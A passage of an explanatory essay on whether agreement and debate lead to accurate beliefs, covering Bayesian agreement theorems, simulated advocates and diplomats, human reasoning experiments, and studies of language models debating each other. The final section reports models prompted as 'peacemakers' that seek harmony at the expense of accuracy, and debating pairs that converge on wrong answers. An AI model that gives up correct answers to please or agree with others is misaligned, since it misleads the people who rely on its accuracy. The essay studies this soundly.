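They agree at once, and both estimates are common knowledge. But each would have said 1/2 whatever they had seen, so neither has learned anything about the other's coin. If they had told each other what they saw, both would have known the answer.

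Geanakoplos and Polemarchakis knew in 1982 that two people could agree in this way without reaching the estimate they would have reached by pooling all their information, but proved that such cases are rare. In their setting, a single step of the process brings both people to the pooled estimate with probability 1.

A slight change to the coins shows why. If each lands heads 51 per cent of the time, Red says 49 per cent after seeing heads and 51 per cent after seeing tails. Blue can tell from this which side Red saw, and so knows the answer.

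This defence depends on Red giving an exact figure. If Red rounds to the nearest 10 per cent, Red says 50 either way and Blue learns nothing. The same happens with Aaronson's three-word messages if the tolerated gap is 0.1, because Red says "medium" in both cases. Few coins cause this problem when estimates are exact, but many do when estimates are rounded, as people's usually are.

The anglers could easily end up in a similar situation. Suppose Red has a diary of which days the mill ran and Blue has a diary of which days the water was warm. Neither diary alone shows whether the mill warms the river, so they might both give a probability of 1/2 and end the discussion. They would have to compare the diaries to find out.

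### When agreement does bring accuracy

*Agreement Implies Accuracy for Substitutable Signals* (Frongillo, Neyman and Waggoner, 2021) shows that two people who agree are also accurate if their pieces of information are substitutes, meaning that what one person saw is worth less to someone who already knows what the other saw. This condition excludes cases like the two coins. "Accurate" here means close to the estimate they would reach by pooling everything they know, which may still be wrong about the world.

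We can measure the worth of information by how much it reduces the expected squared error of an estimate.

| Situation | Error knowing nothing | Knowing what one person saw | Knowing what both saw |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both see the same fair coin. Is it heads? | 0.25 | 0 | 0 |
| Each sees a different toss of a coin that lands on its favoured side 90% of the time. Which side is favoured? | 0.25 | 0.09 | 0.055 |
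| Each sees a different fair coin. Do the coins differ? | 0.25 | 0.25 | 0 |

With the biased coin, one toss reduces the error by 0.16 and a second by only 0.035, so the tosses are substitutes. With two different fair coins, one observation alone does not reduce the error, but it reduces the error by 0.25 for someone who already has the other, so the observations are complements.

The condition has to hold for every pair of ranges to which the two people's information might be narrowed, a stricter requirement that Frongillo and colleagues call rectangle substitutes. Otherwise, a conversation can use up the substitutes and leave only complements. Suppose a friend tosses two fair coins. Four times out of five, the friend tells both anglers whether the coins differ, and otherwise shows each angler one coin. On average, one angler's information reduces the error by 0.2 and the other's reduces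 it by only 0.05 more, so the two pieces of information look like substitutes overall. But when the friend shows each angler a coin, they again agree on a 1/2 chance that the coins differ and learn nothing from each other.

Under this condition, any conversation that brings two people close to agreement also brings them close to the pooled estimate. If the average squared gap between their estimates is at most 4*ε*, then each person's average squared distance from the pooled estimate is at most 10*ε*^(1/3). This guarantee is weak unless they agree very closely, because someone who always says 1/2 has a squared error of at most 0.25, and the guarantee improves on that only when the typical gap is below about 0.008. This is a worst-case limit, so people may do much better in practice.

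Substitutes also make agreement last. Aaronson notes that, in general, two people can nearly agree for a long time and then disagree violently after one more message. Frongillo and colleagues prove that once people with substitutes nearly agree, they can't move far apart again, because they are already close to what they would believe if each knew everything the other knows.

*False Consensus, Information Theory, and Prediction Markets* (2022) gives a similar result for larger groups. If the members' information consists of substitutes and *n* people come within *ε* of consensus, meaning that each has at most *ε* of information left to contribute, then the group has left at most *nε* of its information unpooled.

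Later work gives a guarantee that holds for any prior. Collina, Gupta and colleagues (2025) show in *Collaborative Prediction* that when two Bayesians agree, their estimate is at least as accurate as the best linear function of both people's information, which is roughly the best weighted sum. This guarantee is strong when the question is how many trout the anglers caught between them, because adding the two catches gives the exact answer. It doesn't help with the two coins, because no weighted sum of what the anglers saw predicts better than 1/2.

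People could also keep talking after they first agree, but this may take far too long. *Computationally Efficient Collaborative Communication Via Regularity-Based Coarsening* (Bedaywi, Emmons and colleagues, 2026) studies pairs who have to choose an action together. It defines lasting agreement as the point after which the agreed action never changes. In some cases, the rounds needed to reach it grow in proportion to the number of things each person might have seen. With a million possibilities, that could mean on the order of a million rounds, although either person could state exactly what they saw in 20 bits.

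### Advocates and diplomats

People in these models report their estimates honestly and don't try to win. In *Ill-informed Consensus or Truthful Disagreement* (Stein, Romeijn and Mäs, 2025), the participants have conflicting interests and choose which pieces of evidence to pass on.

Six simulated agents discuss options A, B and C. Three of them would benefit most from A and least from B, and the other three would benefit most from B and least from A. C is second best for everyone. There are 90 arguments, 30 for each option, and each adds to the listener's estimate of how good that option would be for them. An argument for A adds more to the estimate of an agent who really benefits from A.

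The researchers vary how strongly the agents' interests diverge. For an agent that knows all the arguments, the best option is worth 1.2 and the worst 0.8 when divergence is low, and 1.6 and 0.4 when it is high. C is always worth 1. But each agent starts with only 15 random arguments, so it may be wrong about which option is best for it.

On each turn, one agent passes an argument to another. Advocates usually argue for the option they currently favour, and diplomats do the same unless their listener currently likes that option least. The discussion ends when all six agents favour the same option or can no longer reach consensus. Stein and colleagues ran 1,000 discussions for each combination of style and divergence and counted how many ended in consensus.

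| | Low divergence | High divergence |
|---|---|---|
| Advocates | 95% | 8% |
| Diplomats | 16% | 41% |

The reversal happens because, with low divergence, the agents' initial preferences depend mostly on which arguments they happened to receive. If several agents favour the same option by chance, advocates among them persuade others, who then argue for it too. A chance majority grows less easily among diplomats, because some agents rank the majority's option last and diplomats won't give those agents any arguments for it.

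When divergence is high, most agents can tell from the start which option suits them. Advocates of A and B strengthen the convictions of agents who share their interests, and the group splits. A diplomat who favours A will usually argue for C when talking to someone who likes A least. Arguments for C then spread, and sometimes all six agents come to believe that C is best for them.

To check this explanation, the researchers varied other things that affect first impressions. A larger pool of arguments gives each agent more of them, and it produced more consensus among diplomats and less among advocates. A larger group leaves each agent with fewer arguments and had the opposite effect. Giving agents more of the arguments for their own best option, while keeping divergence low, produced results like those of high divergence. So the accuracy of the agents' first impressions matters, whatever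 causes it.

The agents' interests conflict, so they can reach consensus only if somebody is mistaken about which option is best for them. If they all favour A, the three who would benefit most from B are wrong. If they all favour C, all six are wrong, because C is nobody's best option. Stein and colleagues don't say whether consensus or disagreement is better. In a health emergency, a quick decision based on a mistake may be better than continued disagreement, while people who could easily find other partners may do better to disagree.

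The agents also take every argument at face value, which makes selective evidence more persuasive than it should be. Suppose Red has six independent temperature readings. Three each double the odds that the river has warmed, and three each halve them, so together they leave the odds unchanged. If Red truthfully reports only the first three, an unsuspecting listener who started at even odds will arrive at 8 to 1, or 89 per cent. A listener who knew that Red picks favourable readings would be much less persuaded and might ask about the others.

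In this case, Red would have misled the listener less by giving only an honest estimate of 1/2 and no readings. With the two coins, however, honest estimates were useless without the observations, so neither summaries nor details are always better to share.

### Which lessons about strategy carry over

The warning about agreement applies to both kinds of model. Two O+S+ debaters who agree on a falsehood have no argument left that could test it, and two people who both say 1/2 about the coins have no estimate left that would reveal what they saw. People who want the truth therefore need a way to continue after they agree. S+S- debaters attack the position they share, and people with evidence can describe what they observed.

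When people exchange evidence, the nearest equivalent of self-criticism is to volunteer the evidence against your own view. If Red had shared the three unfavourable readings, the listener would have stayed at even odds.

Permanent disagreement is harder to sustain when debaters exchange evidence. Two S+O- debaters can stay at 000 and 111 forever, but Bayesians who share a prior and honestly exchange estimates eventually agree. This result depends heavily on the shared prior. If Red and Blue are unsure how far to trust a thermometer and start with different beliefs about its reliability, they can still disagree after seeing the same long series of readings.

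Exchanging evidence instead of refutations most weakens the case for being reluctant to change one's mind. A debater who is nearly right becomes less accurate, on average, after a first refutation, whereas a Bayesian with a sound prior expects new evidence to make them more accurate, or at least no less so. Changing position may still be inconvenient, as it would be for Blue after writing to the council, but the risk of ending up further from the truth is no longer a reason to avoid it.

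Accommodating the listener is a less reliable way to reach agreement than the refutation models suggest. Starting from the other side's premises helped simulated debaters settle their differences. Diplomats also consider what their listener thinks, but they reach consensus less often than advocates when first impressions are poor. The two practices differ slightly, because a diplomat, unlike a Convert speaker, sometimes stops arguing for their own conclusion.

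Finally, Bayesians would learn more from a refutation debate than the model's debaters do. When arguments are free of error, an S+S- debater runs out of arguments only at the truth. Suppose Red is an S+S- debater who has reached 111 and passes, while Blue is stuck at 011 with a strategy that can never refute that position. If Blue knew Red's strategy, Blue could infer from Red's pass that 111 is true, and adopt it. In the two-debater model, Blue doesn't make this inference and stays at 011, because no further argument comes.

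## Experiments with people and programs that argue

No experiment appears to have assigned the seventeen strategies to real debaters and measured how many true beliefs they ended up with. Handfield and colleagues report only calculations and simulations. A direct test would need propositions the experimenter knows to be true or false, and debaters willing to follow a rule about whose premises to use and which conclusions to argue for. It might be easier to start from existing transcripts. *The effect of diversity on group decision-making* (Karadzhov, Vlachos and Stafford, 2024) analysed 500 online group discussions of a logic puzzle. A researcher could label each argument in such discussions by whose opinions it uses.

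The existing experiments relate to the model less directly. Some test an assumption of the basic model, that people yield to good arguments and resist bad ones. Others show what happens when everyone in a group starts with the same mistake.

### A puzzle that groups solve better than individuals

The best-known puzzle in this research is the Wason selection task. Four cards, each with a letter on one side and a number on the other, show A, K, 4 and 7. People are asked which cards they must turn over to test the rule that every card with a vowel has an even number on its back. The answer is the A and the 7, because only a vowel paired with an odd number would break the rule. The 4 can't break it, whatever is on the other side, but many people choose the 4 and ignore the 7.

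The rule excludes one combination, as an argument does in the two-debater model. To solve the puzzle, people have to look for the combination that would refute the rule instead of cases that fit it.

Moshman and Geil (1998) found that about 9 per cent of students gave the right answer alone and 70 per cent did so in groups, according to *Belief Bias in Individual and Collective Reasoning* (Massolo, Traversi and Alfonso, 2024). Two later studies found increases from 9 to 50 per cent and from 20 to 63 per cent. *Why is dialogical solving of a logical problem more effective* (2011) compared 59 students working alone with 32 pairs and also found that talking helped.

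The groups' 70 per cent success rate is higher than we would expect if they had simply adopted the answer of a member who already knew it. If each person has a 9 per cent chance of solving the puzzle alone, even a group of six would include someone who could solve it only 43 per cent of the time. Some groups probably worked out the answer while they talked.

### Arguments or confidence

Groups might also do well because people with the right answer are more confident and the others defer to them. *Arguments, More Than Confidence, Explain the Good Performance of Reasoning Groups* (Trouche, Sander and Mercier, 2014) tested this explanation against the idea that good arguments persuade people.

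In the first experiment, 42 students in Paris solved three short problems. In one, a bat and a ball cost $1.10 together and the bat costs $1 more than the ball. The ball costs 5 cents, though the answer that first comes to mind is 10. After each problem, the students read a printed argument from an earlier participant, with no indication of how sure that person had been. Students switched answers in 18 of the 40 cases where they had a wrong answer and read an argument for the right one, and in none of the 35 cases where they had the right answer and read an argument for a wrong one.

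A second experiment, with 215 people online, used a different problem. Paul is looking at Linda, and Linda is looking at Patrick. Paul is married and Patrick isn't. Is a married person looking at an unmarried one? The answer is yes, because if Linda is married, she is looking at Patrick, who isn't, and if she is unmarried, Paul is looking at her. Most people say they can't tell without knowing whether Linda is married.

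Of the 166 people who gave the usual wrong answer, 65 switched after reading an argument for the right one, and 62 of those 65 could explain the right answer correctly. None of the 19 people who had solved the problem switched. People who had been more confident in the wrong answer gave it up about as often as the others (42 and 36 per cent). The researchers also changed the question so that the same argument was no longer valid, and only one of 26 people with the right answer was persuaded by it.

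Debate works best in the two-debater model when error rates are low, and these results suggest that people's error rates are low. Bad arguments circulated, but people who understood the problem rejected nearly all of them. However, debaters in the model accept every argument they hear, whereas more than half of the people who read a good argument kept their wrong answer.

People who switched did better than the model's debaters usually do, because the argument about Linda shows which answer is right, not just that some combination of opinions is wrong. The experiments therefore do not test the model's prediction that people who are nearly right tend to become less accurate after a first refutation.

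### Groups that start with the same mistake

In a third experiment, students discussed the Linda problem face to face in groups of three to five. Of the 87 students in the analysis, 22 per cent had solved it alone, and 63 per cent had the right answer after the discussion. In 11 of the 22 groups, at least one member had already solved it, and all 11 groups adopted the right answer. In five of these groups, one person had to persuade peers who all agreed on the wrong answer.

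The other 11 groups are more relevant to the prediction that two O+S+ debaters get stuck once they agree on a falsehood. Eight of them never found the right answer, but three did, although all their members had started with the same wrong one. So a shared mistake was hard but not impossible to escape. Perhaps somebody in those three groups questioned the shared answer aloud, as an S+S- debater would, or just kept thinking about the problem.

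Trouche and colleagues also tested 151 ten-year-olds on arithmetic problems. On two of the problems, groups that included a solver reached the right answer in 14 of 15 cases. On the third, about a stamp collector's purchases and sales, they did so in only 8 of 13, and confident children with the wrong answer often prevailed.

Confidence may matter more when only two people are talking. In a study by Zarnoth and Sniezek (1997), which Trouche and colleagues discuss, pairs solved easy mathematical problems. All 24 pairs whose more confident partner was right adopted that partner's answer, as did 7 of the 12 pairs whose more confident partner was wrong. Some of the less confident partners may also have been wrong, or right only by guessing, so we can't tell how often confidence overcame a good argument. The two-debater model can't represent this influence because its debaters hold every belief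 with the same confidence.

Claidière, Trouche and Mercier found in *Argumentation and the Diffusion of Counter-Intuitive Beliefs* that a surprising but correct answer spread through large groups when people could discuss it. It spread little or not at all when they could only show each other their answers.

### When the answer is hard to demonstrate

All these problems have answers that someone can demonstrate once they have found them, and the benefits of discussion seem to depend on this. Trouche and colleagues point to base-rate problems, whose correct answers experts have long disputed. Arguments for the standard answers were no more convincing than arguments against them. Trouche and colleagues also describe a study by Levin and Druyan (1993) in which discussion made children's answers to a physics problem worse. Solving it required a distinction between ordinary and angular speed that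 the children had probably never learned.

Discussion can fail even when a question has a logically correct answer, if people already believe a conclusion that doesn't follow. Massolo and colleagues asked 239 Argentine students whether eight short arguments were logically valid. About half worked alone and the rest in groups of three to five. The premises of one argument were that no writers are actresses and that some famous women are actresses. Its conclusion was that not all writers are famous women. This is true, but it doesn't follow, because the premises could still hold if every writer were a famous woman who didn't act.

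| Type of argument | Correct alone | Correct in groups |
|---|---|---|
| All valid arguments | 68% | 81% |
| All invalid arguments | 74% | 70% |
| Invalid arguments with believable conclusions | 61% | 50% |

The drop in the last row is less certain than the published statistics suggest, because the analysis counted each group member as a separate observation even though each group gave one joint answer. But a second study, with 115 students, also found that groups were no better at judging invalid arguments.

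This pattern fits the prediction that people who only support beliefs they already share won't discover their mistake. To see that an argument is invalid, someone has to imagine a case in which its premises are true and its conclusion is false. A group whose members all believe the conclusion has little reason to look for such a case.

The anglers' disagreement also differs from the bat-and-ball problem because neither angler can prove by argument alone that the mill discharges waste. The success of groups on logic puzzles therefore gives them only limited reason to expect that arguing will help.

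### Sincere critics and devil's advocates

Experiments on dissent suggest that an argument's effect on people depends on whether the speaker believes it. The two-debater model leaves this out and treats sincere and insincere arguments alike.

Spirituality & Health's *how to make the best decisions* (2018) describes an experiment in which people considered how much compensation to award in a case. Each participant saw arguments supposedly from other people, which the researchers had prepared in advance. Two of these people agreed with the participant that the sum should be low. In some versions, a third argued for a high sum, either sincerely or because the experimenter had asked for a devil's advocate, with identical arguments in both cases. Participants then listed their thoughts so that the researchers could see how many were their own and how many repeated what they had read.

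*Devil's advocate versus authentic dissent* (Nemeth, Brown and Rogers, 2001) reports that in an earlier comparison of sincere dissent with devil's advocacy, a devil's advocate mainly prompted people to think of more support for their original view. The paper's own experiment compared a sincere minority with three kinds of devil's advocate. The group knew that one advocate believed the assigned position and that another opposed it, but did not know the third one's opinion. The sincere minority prompted more good solutions than any of the three. Even the advocate who believed the assigned position was less effective, so the assigned role itself seems to matter.

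These findings contradict the model's assumption that only the content of an argument counts. They give a reason to doubt that strategies such as S-O-, in which speakers use premises they reject, would work as well between people as in the model. But the researchers measured thoughts and solutions, not true beliefs, so the findings don't show which debaters would find more truth.

In *Collective Induction Without Cooperation*, Maciejovsky and Budescu (2007) had people work on the Wason task through competitive auctions, which gave them conflicting incentives. Participants learned as much as people in ordinary cooperative groups, which Maciejovsky and Budescu attribute to the information the auctions pooled and to feedback from payoffs. The model's debaters never receive such feedback, so the result doesn't show that people who argue to win will find the truth. The Open Encyclopedia of Cognitive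 Science's *Reasoning and Argumentation* concludes that discussion helps most when people have common incentives but disagree about something.

In a closer test of the cooperative dilemmas, researchers would tell some pairs to argue to win and others to argue to learn, then count their true beliefs. They would also have to measure how much people dislike changing their minds, because the dilemmas depend on that dislike.

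### Hearing the other side

Exposure to opposing views can increase disagreement. Bail and colleagues (2018), in *Exposure to opposing views on social media can increase political polarization*, studied American Democrats and Republicans who visited Twitter at least three times a week. They paid a randomly selected group to spend a month following an automated account that shared messages from politicians, media organisations and opinion leaders on the other side. Republicans who followed the liberal account became substantially more conservative. Democrats who followed the conservative account became slightly more liberal, but this change was small enough to be due to chance.

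Later studies suggest such reactions are not typical. Guess and Coppock (2020) ran three large survey experiments and found no evidence that information contradicting people's views strengthened those views. Levy (2021) randomly offered Facebook users subscriptions to liberal or conservative news outlets. News from the other side made people less hostile to the opposing party but had no detectable effect on their political opinions.

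If the Republicans' reaction is real, the two-debater model leaves out a cause of disagreement. Two S+O- debaters can move from partial agreement to complete opposition, but only because they argue against opinions they share, not because they resent what the other has said. Levy's result looks more like a debate between two S+S+ debaters, who listen to each other and mostly keep their original opinions. However, these studies exposed people to messages without asking them to debate anyone, so they do not test the model's predictions about pairs of strategies.

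### Language models that debate without a judge

Researchers can control the debaters much more closely when both are language models. In the usual setup, each model answers a question, reads the other's answer and explanation, and answers again.

In *Peacemaker or Troublemaker*, Yao, Shang and colleagues (2025) ran five-round debates between models. They used Qwen3-32B and Llama 3.3-70B, which are far weaker than today's best systems. The questions tested academic knowledge (MMLU Pro) and everyday knowledge (CommonsenseQA). The table compares each pair's percentage of correct answers with that of one model working alone, or of the better model when the pair combines different models.

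| Debaters | MMLU Pro, alone | MMLU Pro, debate | CommonsenseQA, alone | CommonsenseQA, debate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen and Qwen | 66.5 | 66.6 | 85.5 | 83.6 |
| Llama and Llama | 62.9 | 62.0 | 85.0 | 83.7 |
| Qwen and Llama | 66.5 | 65.8 | 85.5 | 81.0 |

Debate between two models barely improved accuracy on the academic questions and lowered it on the everyday ones. When one debater started with the right answer to an everyday question and the other with a wrong one, both ended up right less than a fifth of the time. In the rest of the debates, they either agreed on a wrong answer or still disagreed at the end. The students who discussed the Linda problem did far better, since every group with a member who had solved it adopted the right answer.

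Yao and colleagues then varied how agreeable the models were, with eight levels of instructions ranging from a "troublemaker" that reasons independently to a "peacemaker" that seeks harmony even if that makes it less accurate. On CommonsenseQA, two copies of Qwen did worst, at 82.0 per cent, when both were peacemakers. Their best combination of levels reached 83.9 per cent, but this was only three more correct answers out of 1,221 than they gave without such instructions. Qwen paired with Llama did best, at 82.1 per cent, when both were troublemakers.

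Yao and colleagues recommend combining the two dispositions. They base this advice on the best of dozens of combinations, chosen after seeing the results, which makes small differences look more important than they are. On CommonsenseQA, no combination matched the score Qwen got alone.

The results fit the model's prediction that reaching agreement can make debaters less accurate. They don't test the model's argument strategies, because the instructions changed how readily a debater gave in, not which premises and conclusions it used. In the two-debater model, all debaters give in equally readily.

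### Different models and identical copies

Pecher's master's thesis, *Social Reasoning in Machines* (2026), came closer to testing a strategy. Each model had to point out errors in the others' answers, which resembles O+O-, although the critics could also attack a correct answer. Four different models answered 100 questions about common misconceptions and went through four rounds of criticism and revision. Their accuracy improved overall and their scores moved closer together.

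Pecher then changed one part of the procedure at a time. When the criticism was irrelevant, the larger models hardly changed and the smaller ones got worse. When each model revised its answers without hearing from the others, scores stayed almost constant. The improvement therefore seems to have come from relevant criticism, not from having another chance to answer.

Groups of four identical models did not improve, and some got slightly worse. This is harder to reconcile with the two-debater model, in which bold debaters can refute a false position even if they all share it. In that model, a debater can produce any argument its strategy allows. Copies of one language model probably share many of the same blind spots, so telling them to criticise may not help them find the argument they need. Estornell and Liu reach a similar conclusion mathematically in *Multi-LLM Debate*. Under their assumptions,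 adding copies of a model makes another round less likely to change the leading idea, and a shared misconception lowers the group's expected accuracy.

In the thesis's only test with two debaters, a very small model faced a very large one for ten rounds. Both levelled off after three or four rounds, and their combined performance changed little. Pecher ran this test three times on only 50 questions, so it could easily have missed a modest effect.

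### Debate compared with a vote

Neither Yao and colleagues nor Pecher compared debate with a vote among independent answers. In larger groups, such a vote might produce some of the improvement seen after debate. For example, three copies of Qwen scored 72.1 per cent on MMLU Pro after debating, compared with 66.5 per cent for one copy.

Pecher cites earlier tests in which debate did not reliably beat self-consistency, a method that samples several answers from one model and takes the most common. In *Debate or Vote*, Choi, Zhu and Li (2025) separated the effects of voting and debating on seven sets of questions and found that voting alone accounted for most of the improvement usually attributed to debate.

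Groups solve logic puzzles more often by discussing them than by voting. If five students each have a 22 per cent chance of solving the Linda problem, a majority will be right only about 7 per cent of the time. After discussion, 14 of 22 groups (64 per cent) had the right answer. A lone student who has solved the problem would lose a vote, but in a discussion that student can show the others why they are wrong.
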